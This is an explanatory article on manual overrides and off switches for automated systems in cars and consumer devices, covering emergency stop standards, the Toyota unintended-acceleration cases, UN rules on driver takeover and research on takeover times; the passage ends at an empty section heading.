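# Manual Override and Off Switches for AI in Cars, Phones and Home Devices

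## What opt-in, override and disconnection mean, and how the controls are built

A manual override is a control that lets a person take over a task from an automated system. An off switch ends the automated function. Both ideas are old. Photographers turn off autofocus, and a cord tied to a jet-ski rider stops the engine if the rider falls into the water. But more everyday equipment now runs on software: cars steer themselves along motorways, phones listen for spoken commands, and heating systems set the temperature. Much of the exact vocabulary for these controls comes from the engineers who build industrial machinery, who have worked longest on how a person stops a machine that moves by itself.

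### Three controls on one device

Adaptive cruise control, for example, has opt-in, override and disconnection controls. It holds a car at a speed the driver sets, and uses radar or a camera to slow down behind a slower car. It is opt-in because it stays off until the driver deliberately turns it on by pressing a button. A default-on function, by contrast, runs unless the user turns it off, and may turn itself on again the next time the car starts.

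An override is a user's action that takes precedence over a system's command while the system is running. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for the field, gives the example of a driver who brakes after noticing that cruise control is not keeping its distance in a bend. Overrides differ in what happens afterwards. In most cars, pressing the brake cancels cruise control until the driver switches it on again, while pressing the accelerator overrides it only until the driver releases the pedal. The car then returns to the set speed.

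Disconnection goes further by cutting a function off from its power, its sensors, the network or its actuators (the parts that move something), so that it cannot act. If a mechanic unplugs the radar of a car that relies on it, adaptive cruise control cannot work because it cannot measure the gap ahead. The "off" button on the steering wheel is weaker because it changes what the software does but leaves the software wired to the brakes.

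An override also depends on the designers giving the human's commands priority over the machine's, which they do not always do. In 1994 the pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 tried to continue a landing while the autopilot was in go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The designers had programmed that mode to ignore manual control. The pilots' and autopilot's commands worked against each other until the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing many people. The manufacturer later reprogrammed the autopilot so that manual control would always take priority.

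### From the button to the motor

The simplest off switch is the one on a table fan. It sits in the wire that feeds the motor, and turning it off pulls two pieces of metal apart. This is a hardware switch: it breaks an electrical circuit, so software cannot undo it. With a software switch, the effect depends on a program doing what its authors intended. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops known as ISO 13850, divides stopping equipment into input, processing and output elements, and the same division helps with a consumer device. Suppose the fan has a soft-touch button and a small computer. A press then travels like this:

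1. The button changes the voltage on one of the computer's inputs. (So far there is no software to go wrong.)
2. The program reads that input and matches it to the command "stop". If the program has frozen, it never reads the input. If it has a bug, it may discard the press as electrical noise, or give priority to some other command.
3. The computer sends the command to the drive, the electronics that feed current to the motor. Where the two communicate over a data network, the message can arrive late or get lost.
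4. The drive stops feeding current. Many drives run software of their own, which can freeze in its turn.

A microphone can be muted by a hardware switch or by software. A hardware switch disconnects the microphone's power or signal line, so no sound reaches a chip. With a software mute, the microphone still produces a signal and a chip still converts it to digital data, but a program discards the data. If there is a fault, or if another program has access to the audio, the data could still be used. If the same software controls the mute light, the light may stay on while this happens.

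A control's appearance is a poor guide to which kind it is. A metal knob that clicks may only send input to a program. A better test is whether the control would still work if the computer had crashed.

Hardware also fails when contacts weld together or wires break. Machine builders therefore usually wire a stop button as "normally closed", meaning that the machine can run only while current flows through the button. Pressing the button interrupts the current and stops the machine. A broken wire does the same, so the machine sometimes stops when nobody wants it to.

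A stop button can also work acceptably through electronics. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines (IEC, 2016), lets a builder remove power by disconnecting the motor, declutching it, or using a drive that electronically withholds the current needed to produce any force. Electronics that perform a safety function have to meet separate reliability standards, which ISO 13850 refers to. A stop command is weak if it depends entirely on the ordinary program that runs everything else. However, for "emergency switching off", which protects people from electric shock and other electrical hazards, IEC 60204-1 requires electromechanical switches that cut the incoming supply.

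### The emergency stop

ISO defines an emergency stop, the function behind the red mushroom-shaped button on factory machines, as one that a person starts with a single action and that is meant to avert or reduce danger to people, the machine or the work in progress. It has to be available at all times and overrides every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as those that release trapped people or put out fires.

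After someone presses the button, the stop stays in effect until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must only allow the machine to be started again, not start it, so that releasing the button doesn't set the machine moving while a colleague still has a hand in the mechanism.

ISO requires the stop function to be designed so that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A frightened person has no time to work out whether stopping will make things worse, so the designer has to settle that question beforehand. This is hard to achieve, and much of the later discussion of stop categories and cars is about that difficulty.

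ISO treats the emergency stop button as a complementary measure. It supplements guards and other safeguards and is never a substitute for them, because it does nothing until a person has noticed the danger and reached it. The standard does not apply to hand-held or hand-operated machines, or to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Three ways to stop, and when cutting the power is dangerous

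IEC sorts stops by what happens to the power that drives the machine's moving parts:

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the moving parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled | Cut at once |
| 1 | Under control | Kept on during the stop, then cut |
| 2 | Under control | Kept on, even at standstill |

Category 0 is the closest to pulling the plug, and it has the fewest parts that can fail. But a motor without power cannot brake, so a heavy roller that the motor could have slowed quickly will coast instead. Anyone who assumes the machine is safe because the motor is off may reach in too early. *Definitions*, from the motor drive maker Schneider Electric, warns people to stay out of the machine's zone while it coasts.

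Category 1 suits a machine that needs power to stop well. Some grinding machines and lathes hold a steel workpiece with a magnetic chuck, a plate that in many designs grips only while current flows. If all the power were cut at once, the chuck would release the steel while it was still spinning. So the machine brakes while the chuck holds, and then power to the motor is cut. ISO gives magnetic chucks and brakes as examples of equipment that may have to keep working through an emergency stop. The drawback of category 1 is that braking depends on a working control system. Schneider Electric describes this controlled phase on its own drives as not safety-relevant, so safety relies on the removal of power that follows.

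An example for category 2 is a robot arm holding a heavy part above a workbench. If the arm has no brake that engages by itself, cutting the power drops the part on anyone underneath. Keeping the motors on holds the part up, but they can start moving again if something goes wrong.

This is why IEC normally allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, with the choice based on a risk assessment of the particular machine. If cutting the power would create a new danger, the power may stay on, provided that the machine monitors whether it is staying still and safely removes the power if it moves. A machine may need more than one kind of stop. The robot arms described in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* can make all three, depending on the circumstances.

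### Driver assistance and automated driving

A category 0 stop is poorly suited to a car at motorway speed, because the car would keep rolling in traffic without power and might also lose its power steering. Who should stop the car, and how, depends on who is driving, which the levels of driving automation define.

SAE International numbers the levels of driving automation from 0 (no automation) to 5. For override and off switches, the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and a Level 2 system does both. Both are forms of driver assistance, in which a human is still the driver, has to supervise the system all the time, and does the rest of the driving. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task within set conditions, with no one supervising the road, and is called an automated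 driving system.

The levels describe the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human actually does. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only momentarily and doesn't change the driver's role.

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must be ready for a takeover, the return to manual control, when the system requests one. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a safe stop without any human help. SAE calls this the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The car might pull onto the hard shoulder and turn on its hazard lights, or it might stop in its lane. In one of SAE's examples,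 the car's main electrical supply fails and the system uses a backup supply to reach this state, because stopping safely takes power, as it does with the magnetic chuck. If the computers fail, a separate function of the vehicle may still stop it wherever it is, but SAE does not count this as reaching a minimal risk condition.

The human's right to interrupt gets weaker as the automation level rises. A driver using assistance can brake or steer at any time. SAE expects a Level 3 system to hand over when the person asks. A Level 4 or 5 system may delay the handover, for example until the car is through a tight curve or has left a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human to drive in safely. The designers may also rule out a takeover to reduce the risk of a crash. In a vehicle with no controls for a driver, passengers may have an emergency stop lever, which signals the software to stop the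 vehicle.

SAE first issued this vocabulary in January 2014 and revised it in April 2021, but it is still not quite settled. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to SAE's document, is marked for revision. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted regulation number 185 on automated driving systems, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs. One of the last changes to the draft replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a single table.

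### The AI mode switcher

*AI Mode Switcher*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is a software design pattern (a reusable solution to a common problem) for letting people switch the AI part of a product on and off. The user or operator can choose which decisions to leave to AI while the product is running. Normally the designer makes that choice once.

Besides a switch, the pattern lets a human expert approve or overrule a decision before the system carries it out, for instance by skipping a route the navigation system has calculated. If the decision has already taken effect, a fallback returns the system to its earlier state. A built-in guard keeps the AI from running outside the conditions it was designed for, and a complaints channel lets users report bad decisions and near misses. CSIRO's examples of existing uses all come from vehicles: Tesla's Autopilot, whose features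 drivers can turn on and off; Waymo cars with a human safety driver; and a Baidu minibus that switches to manual driving when the attendant brakes.

The pattern is useful as a list of things to provide, but it gives less detail on how to build them. For example, it doesn't specify whether the switch should be hardware or software. CSIRO compares the switcher to a kill switch that could shut the AI down immediately, and gives turning off an automated driving system as an example. Machine engineers would want to examine that kind of stop first. The fallback makes sense for a thermostat setting or an edited photo, but it can't undo a lane change.

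CSIRO names two drawbacks. Switching the AI on and off can disrupt a system that has to react in real time, and with the AI off, the product works only as well as its other components allow. The second drawback seems more serious for consumer goods, because an off switch is of little use if the maker has provided no other way to work the device.

### What to ask of each control

Cars, phones and beds have little in common mechanically, but the same questions apply to the controls on all of them.

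The person using the device may hold the control, but so may its owner, a passenger, the maker or a public authority. Several of them may hold controls over the same function.

The person who can reach the off switch is sometimes not the person in danger, as when a driver turns off a system that brakes for pedestrians.

The time a person has to use a control must also cover noticing that something is wrong and remembering which control does what.

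And does it still work when the software has crashed, or the network is down?

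## Toyota's unintended acceleration cases and the engine stop button

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in its *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), defined unintended acceleration roughly as any gain in speed that a car's driver did not mean to cause. Between October 2009 and January 2010, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles over the problem. AI was not involved, but software already processed the driver's input from the accelerator pedal and, in some models, from the off switch before it reached the engine.

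In older cars, the accelerator pedal pulls a cable that opens the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle starting with the 2002 model year. Sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer reads them and controls how far a motor opens the valve. Some models also replaced the ignition key, which is a hardware switch, with a push button that acts as a software switch.

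### A borrowed car with the wrong floor mat

In 2007 NHTSA investigated Toyota's Lexus ES 350 after owners complained that it kept accelerating when they lifted their foot off the pedal. In its *ODI Resume* (2007), the closing summary from its defects office, NHTSA traced the problem to a rubber floor mat sold as an accessory. If the mat wasn't hooked to the floor, it could slide forward and trap the pedal at full throttle. That July, a driver drove about eight miles on a California interstate at more than 100 mph before a crash that killed someone in another car. Toyota recalled about 55,000 mats and wrote to owners. The recall did not change the pedal, the stop button or the engine software.

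On 28 August 2009 Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving his wife, his 13-year-old daughter and his brother-in-law, Chris Lastrella, along a freeway near San Diego. The car was a 2009 Lexus ES 350 that a dealer had lent him that morning while servicing his own Lexus. Two witnesses later told investigators that they had seen the car on the hard shoulder at between 25 and 45 mph. Within about a minute it passed them at 80 mph or more, with hazard lights flashing. Lastrella called 911 and told the dispatcher that the accelerator was stuck, they were doing 120 mph and they had no brakes. He did not answer when the dispatcher asked whether they could turn the car off. Where the freeway ended, the Lexus hit another car, went through a fence and struck an embankment, and all four people in the Lexus died.

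NHTSA's inspectors found a floor mat made for a different Lexus model, an SUV, with neither of its clips fastened. The lower edge of the accelerator pedal had bonded to the rubber mat, and the brakes showed signs of long, hard use, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fatal Toyota crash detailed*.

Another customer had borrowed the same car a few days earlier, and the pedal had stuck for him too. According to the sheriff's report in NHTSA's file, he had accelerated briskly to get ahead of a truck, and the car kept accelerating to 80 or 85 mph. He held the brake down hard and pushed the stop button a few times, but the button did nothing. Once he had slowed to 25 or 30 mph, he pulled onto the shoulder, shifted into neutral and stopped. He told the receptionist about the mat when he returned the car.

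### Brake, neutral and stop button

Most drivers in this position will brake first. In a petrol car of this kind, a booster uses suction from the engine to multiply the force of the driver's foot. The pistons create this suction by drawing air past a nearly closed throttle. When the throttle is wide open, air flows in freely and the suction largely disappears. The booster holds enough in reserve for one full press of the pedal. Each time the driver releases the pedal and presses it again, the booster loses some of this reserve and the engine does not replace it, so after a few presses the driver is braking with muscle alone.

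NHTSA's engineers found that stopping a 2007 ES 350 normally took 30 pounds of force on the brake pedal (about 14 kg). With the throttle stuck open and the brakes' power assistance depleted, it took more than 150 pounds (68 kg), and the stopping distance grew from less than 200 feet to more than 1,000 feet (about 300 metres).

Brakes also grip less as they overheat. A car at 120 mph has four times the kinetic energy it has at 60, and with the throttle open the brakes must absorb the energy the engine keeps adding as well. So the driver's best chance was to press the pedal once, as hard as possible, and keep pressing. Some of the owners NHTSA interviewed had pumped the pedal instead, and others had used the brakes to hold the speed down while they worked out what was wrong.

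Shifting into neutral was probably the driver's best option. It disconnects the engine from the wheels but leaves it running, so the power steering still works. But the ES 350's lever moved through a gate with a side branch for choosing gears by hand, and the "N" on the printed diagram was closest to that branch. Many owners told NHTSA that they could not find neutral immediately. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota's runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*, Toyota spokesman Brian Lyons conceded that a driver could confuse the positions. A driver who does find neutral hears the engine race, which may make the problem seem worse. Investigators could not establish which gear Saylor's car was in.

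While the car was moving, the stop button worked only if the driver held it down for three seconds. A delay helps prevent an accidental touch from cutting the engine on a motorway, but a frightened person tends to jab at a button, and short presses had no effect. At 120 mph the car travels 528 feet (161 metres) in three seconds. The dashboard had no instruction to hold the button, and the manual for the 2007 model mentioned the procedure without giving the time. A manual that the Los Angeles Times examined gave the time, beneath a warning not to touch the switch while driving.

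Saylor's own Lexus had the same kind of button, and the manual in its glove box explained the three-second hold. The sheriff's investigator still thought it unlikely that Saylor knew about it. Another borrower, whose own car also had a button, told the investigator he had never heard of the hold.

Another drawback is that cutting the engine, which is close to a category 0 stop, removes power assistance for both steering and brakes. Even so, the brakes then have to overcome only the car's momentum. The larger fault was that, unlike with an emergency stop on a factory machine, drivers had to have read about the button to use it.

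### How brake-throttle override works

Brake-throttle override makes the brake pedal do the job that drivers expect of it. It works like this:

1. The driver presses the brake, and a switch at the pedal signals this to the engine computer.
2. The program checks the accelerator sensors. With a trapped pedal, they show that the accelerator is down too.
3. The program gives the brake priority and commands the throttle back to idle, whatever the accelerator sensors read.
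4. The engine stops driving the car forward. Its suction returns and refills the booster, so the driver gets power-assisted brakes back.

Toyota's cars already had most of what a brake override needed. When NHTSA's engineers steered the 2007 Lexus hard enough to trigger its electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, the computer closed the throttle even though the accelerator was still trapped. Braking improved immediately, but the throttle opened again when the manoeuvre ended. The Camry also had a form of brake override, but it operated only in "limp home" mode, after the computer had detected a faulty pedal sensor. A trapped pedal did not trigger this mode because the sensors were working and correctly registered that the pedal was down.

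After the San Diego crash, Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles, and later another 1.1 million, to reshape or replace the pedals. NHTSA also pressed Toyota to add brake override, and Toyota did so for models with a stop button but not for those with a key. In NHTSA's later tests on five Camrys, brake override shortened stopping distances with the throttle open.

Brake override is software, so it needs a working computer, and it works only when the driver's foot is on the brake. The argument over Toyota soon focused on both limits.

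### What NHTSA and NASA found

In early 2010, several witnesses told Congress they suspected an electronic fault. NHTSA asked NASA, which has long experience with safety-critical electronics, to look for one. NASA's engineers studied the throttle software and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels required for certification. NHTSA acquired 20 Camrys, nine of them from owners who had complained, and reviewed complaints, warranty repairs and crashes.

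They found no electronic cause of large throttle openings and no fault in the throttle system that would weaken the brakes. They did find smaller problems, including short circuits in some older pedal sensors caused by "tin whiskers", hair-thin crystals that grow from tin plating. The affected cars hesitated and then jerked forward, but the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal.

The newer sensors had a more serious weakness, at least in theory. Two particular electrical faults, occurring in the right order and within narrow ranges of resistance, could open the throttle without the driver pressing the pedal and without the computer detecting a problem. NHTSA had a good reason to doubt that this was happening on the road. For every undetected pair of faults, there should be many more just outside those ranges, which the computer would detect and record as a trouble code. NHTSA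 searched the warranty records for such cases and found none. But this reasoning covers only faults that leave a code, and a program that stops running might not leave one.

NASA reported that it did not find an electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Ray LaHood, the US transport secretary, went further and declared that there was "no electronic-based cause" of it, "Period," as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a car safety consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to work out how NHTSA and NASA had reached their conclusions.

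### Bookout v. Toyota

Two years later, an Oklahoma jury heard a different account of the software. In 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped down a ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment, killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*, this was the first unintended-acceleration trial in which the plaintiffs built their case around Toyota's electronics.

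The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who had led a team of seven through Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland. He described the work in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). The Camry's engine computer ran 24 small programs, or tasks, which were all meant to run continuously. Barr argued that a single flipped bit in the wrong place in memory could stop one task while the others kept running. If that task controlled the throttle, the throttle could stay open. Barr and another expert, Phillip Koopman, also said that some task failures would disable the fail-safe, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). In one of Barr's examples, the throttle stuck for 30 seconds at more than 90 mph and no fail-safe acted.

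Barr testified that such defects could have caused the crash, not that one did. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Beasley Allen, the plaintiffs' law firm, pointed to a 150-foot skid mark from the right rear tyre as proof that she was braking. The mark shows that she was trying to stop, but it doesn't establish which pedal her foot was on, because the firm itself says she had also pulled the parking brake, which can lock a rear wheel by itself.

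The jury found the software defective and awarded $3 million in damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could decide on punitive damages, but told the press that it strongly disagreed with the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2013). Toyota had won three earlier jury verdicts, but *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) notes that none of those cases had alleged the defect Barr described. Because of the settlement, no higher court weighed Barr's evidence against NASA's.

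Whether or not he was right about Bookout's car, Barr identified a weakness in brake override. If the override runs on the same computer as the throttle, a fault that jams the throttle may also disable the override. A switch that cuts the ignition or the fuel pump directly does not have this problem.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

Many drivers who report unintended acceleration have their foot on the accelerator and believe it is on the brake. In 2010 NHTSA inspected 58 Toyotas after crashes blamed on unintended acceleration. It read their event data recorders where it could. These devices store pedal and speed data from the last seconds before an impact. Six cases yielded no usable data, and 12 turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. NHTSA attributed one of the remaining 40 to a trapped pedal and 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

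Brake override would not have helped most of those 39 drivers. In 29 cases the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second or so. A stop button would hardly have helped either, because most of these crashes started at 15 mph or less, typically in a car park or driveway, and were over in seconds. The pattern is also older than the electronic throttle. Among 1998–2001 Camrys, which had a cable throttle, three quarters of the reported crashes began at low speed while the driver was trying to brake.

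Critics disputed the recorder data, although NHTSA had checked it against independent instruments on a test track. Pedal design may also share the blame. On the Camrys NHTSA measured, Toyota had moved the accelerator closer to the brake from 2002, and the two pedals felt more alike than before. NHTSA thought this might make drivers more likely to confuse them but had no evidence that it did.

The long, high-speed incidents are a separate problem. NHTSA had no reason to believe that drivers pressing the wrong pedal caused them, and it judged them the most dangerous kind. They were also rare. By the end of 2010, NHTSA had received 75 complaints about fatal incidents, covering 93 deaths, and it could trace only one of those incidents, the San Diego crash, to the vehicle. The other confirmed case was the 2007 interstate crash, which nobody had reported as a complaint. Five people died in the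 two crashes. An off switch is useful in cases like these, where the driver had miles in which to act.

### The rules that NHTSA proposed

In December 2011, NHTSA (2011) proposed a standard procedure for stop buttons. The driver would have to hold the button for at least half a second, whether the car was moving or not, and the engine would have to shut down within one second of the first push. At 120 mph, the car would travel 176 feet in that second, instead of 528 feet over three seconds. SAE International had already taken up the problem. Its recommended practice J2948 covers the design of keyless ignition controls, but automakers are free to ignore it, whereas NHTSA's proposal would have bound them. As of May 2023, the ignition standard that the proposal was meant to change had not been amended in 17 years, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2023).

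NHTSA did not adopt a rule on brake override either. In April 2012 it proposed requiring override in vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds with an electronic throttle. It withdrew the proposal in May 2019, writing that it saw no present "safety need" for the requirement, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Auto safety regulator scraps its proposal to prevent unintended acceleration* (2019). By then manufacturers had voluntarily put override in all 2018 passenger vehicles. NHTSA also dropped a plan to extend its rule that the engine must return to idle when the driver releases the pedal. It first wanted a broader understanding of how to design electronic control systems safely, more or less the subject on which Barr and NASA had disagreed.

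Safety advocates objected that carmakers may have installed override only because a rule was coming, and that they could now leave it out or sell it as an extra, Automotive Fleet reported. The 2019 coverage gives no sign that any carmaker planned to do either. But the withdrawal leaves the quality of the systems up to carmakers because, as Insurance Journal (2019) noted, NHTSA will not set a braking distance that a car with override must achieve. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed letting vehicles that only an automated system can drive omit the brake pedal, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

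## Hands-free driver assistance and the time a driver needs to take over

Hands-free systems steer, brake and accelerate on motorways with nobody holding the wheel. Unlike the drivers in the Toyota cases, who were already steering when the trouble began, a driver using one of these systems may have both hands in their lap. Most systems require the driver to keep watching the road, while a few let the driver look away until they get a warning to take over. In both cases, safety depends partly on how quickly the driver can do so.

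Two regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe govern how drivers switch such systems on, overrule them and switch them off. Carmakers must meet them to get a model approved in the countries that apply them. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that works at up to 130 km/h; the regulation's first version set the limit at 60 km/h. The function may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

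### Turning the system on, overriding it and turning it off

Under both regulations, the system is off each time the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action turns it on. An engine that restarts itself at a traffic light doesn't count as a new start. The system can be turned on only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the system has found no fault that affects safety. Under Regulation 157, the car must also confirm that the driver is able to take over and that its event recorder is working.

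The ways out differ more:

| Control | Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | Regulation 157 (automated driving) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Overrides speed control if the driver brakes harder than the system; assistance does not resume until the driver acts again | Overrides speed control on the same condition; turns the system off if the driver is also holding the wheel |
| Accelerator | Overrides speed control, which then resumes | May override speed control; turns the system off if the driver is also holding the wheel |
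| Steering wheel | Overrides steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons | Overrides steering above a force and duration that the manufacturer sets |
| Off button | Works at any time | Needs protection against accidental use, such as a double press |

Fifty newtons is roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, so an adult can overrule a Regulation 171 system with one hand.

Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car's off button to be protected against accidental presses, because the person in the driver's seat may be reading when a sleeve brushes it. An emergency stop, by contrast, has to work with a single action. The car must also make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off, for instance by having the button on the wheel. One permitted form of protection is a long press, the design that failed drivers of the Lexus ES 350. In a Level 3 car, however,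 the driver can also switch the system off by taking the wheel and steering or braking.

If the driver presses the brake with no hands on the wheel, a car with a Regulation 157 system slows down, keeps steering and immediately requests a takeover. The system stays on because otherwise nobody would be steering.

After the driver turns either kind of system off, emergency braking stays on, but the car must not switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise the driver could believe they had full control when they had only part of it.

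The detailed rules of Regulation 157 allow exceptions to the driver's control, although UNECE writes in its introduction that the driver can always override the system. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, for example by steering into a car alongside, it may weaken or ignore that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. These rules depart from the principle that manual control always wins, which the manufacturer adopted after the crash of Flight 140. A driver who has just looked up from a book may well steer before checking the mirrors, but the software may also be wrong about the collision.

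The car must record every time it weakens or ignores the driver's input, along with each activation, takeover request and return to manual driving. The recorded times need to be accurate only to within one second, which is coarse for a dispute about who was driving two seconds before a crash.

### From the first warning to a stopped car

When a Regulation 157 system reaches a situation that it can't continue through, it issues what UNECE calls a transition demand. If the driver does nothing, events follow this order:

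1. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound or a vibration. Films and games on its built-in screens stop. The car keeps driving.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel.
3. After ten seconds at the earliest, the car begins to stop itself. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes at a target of no more than 4 m/s², about half as hard as a full emergency stop. It stops in its lane, or somewhere safer if it is able to change lanes.
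4. Once the car has stopped, the system turns off, and the driver can't use it again until the next engine start.

At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. An inattentive driver therefore has at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre between the first warning and standstill. If there is a severe failure, the regulation allows the car to begin stopping immediately.

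The ten seconds a driver has to take over are too long to help with a sudden obstacle. At 130 km/h, the sensors must have a range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds. The car therefore has to respond to a stationary lorry by itself, and braking at 5 m/s² stops it within 130 metres. The driver is needed for roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and the end of the motorway. When the system knows about one of these in advance, it must issue the takeover request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond.

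The system also checks that the driver is available to respond by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it gives a warning, and after 15 more seconds it must issue a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

Regulation 171 has no transition demand of this kind, because the human is driving the whole time, so its warnings are about inattention. In the original text, a driver who looks away from the road gets a warning within five seconds and a stronger one within another three. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin to stop itself within ten seconds of the stronger warning. The car therefore begins to stop at most 18 seconds after the driver looks away, and at 130 km/h it travels 650 metres in that time.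 For a driver who watches the road but keeps both hands off the wheel, the same process can take 30 seconds. A driver who causes more than one such stop can't use the system for the rest of the drive.

These times run from when the driver's attention lapses. They do not help if the system fails to detect something in the road, because it then has nothing to warn about. UNECE accepts that driver assistance may not recognise some conditions and expects the driver to notice them. How long the driver has to take over then depends on the traffic.

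The original Regulation 171 required hands on the wheel and contained only a placeholder for hands-off rules. In December 2024, a UNECE working party proposed letting systems skip the hands-on request and start manoeuvres on their own (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). The amendments took effect on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). By November, BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly in the world, to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported. An April 2026 proposal would also allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads, at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). Without hands-on requests, the main check on the driver is a camera that tracks the eyes.

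### How long drivers take to respond

Some researchers measure takeover time until the driver's hands touch the wheel, and others until the first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than ten per cent. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, uses the later point. Getting hands onto the wheel is mostly a reflex and takes about as long in easy situations as in hard ones, so it is a poor indication of whether the driver has understood the road.

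By this measure, the typical driver is fairly quick. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, covered 520 takeover cases, most of them from experiments. Their mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds. The average was 1.14 seconds in a separate set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Simulator results may therefore not carry over directly to real cars, although the two sets probably differ in other ways, such as who was driving and how urgent the situation was.

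Some drivers take much longer than average to take over, so a system that allows only for the average driver will give many people too little time. Mean takeover times in the 2019 meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton found in 2017 that drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

Drivers are slower to take over in dense traffic. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation made much less difference. The evidence on age is mixed. Körber's group found no significant effect, but in a 2018 study of drivers who had been reading, the older ones took 4.33 seconds and the younger ones 3.61. Adding a vibration to a visual warning shortened the response time of people watching a video from 2.42 seconds to 1.88. These times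 are averages, and drivers in the same condition often differed by a second or more.

After the first input, the driver still has to work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out without swerving or braking too hard. Researchers therefore study the time budget, the time between the warning and the point where the system can no longer handle the situation. Seven seconds is a common choice, but Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation around them. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds.

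Liang and colleagues then took ten of these studies and subtracted the time drivers needed to begin responding from the time each study recommended giving them. Drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average, which left another 6 seconds, or more than two thirds of the recommended time. The calculation is rough because it averages studies with different speeds, roads and standards for a good takeover. But it suggests that quoting takeover time alone makes the task look about three times as quick as it is.

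The table converts these times into distance for a car that does not slow down:

| Time | At 60 km/h | At 100 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 m | 28 m | 36 m |
| 2.72 seconds (average takeover time) | 45 m | 76 m | 98 m |
| 7 seconds (common time budget) | 117 m | 194 m | 253 m |
| 8.65 seconds (average takeover time plus buffer) | 144 m | 240 m | 312 m |
| 10 seconds (Regulation 157 minimum before stopping) | 167 m | 278 m | 361 m |
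| 19.79 seconds (slowest mean in the 2019 meta-analysis) | 330 m | 550 m | 715 m |

Regulation 157 gives drivers ten seconds to take over, slightly more than the average driver needs. The slowest drivers need longer, and the car protects them by stopping by itself.

Giving every driver much more time to take over has possible drawbacks. Drivers use some of the extra time: in a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, they took 2.07 seconds to take over when they had three seconds and 3.47 when they had eleven. A very early request can also seem like a false alarm. However, older participants in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a buffer. They hypothesize that takeovers improve as the time budget grows and then slowly get worse, and they call for experiments to measure this relationship.

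### What happens after the driver takes over

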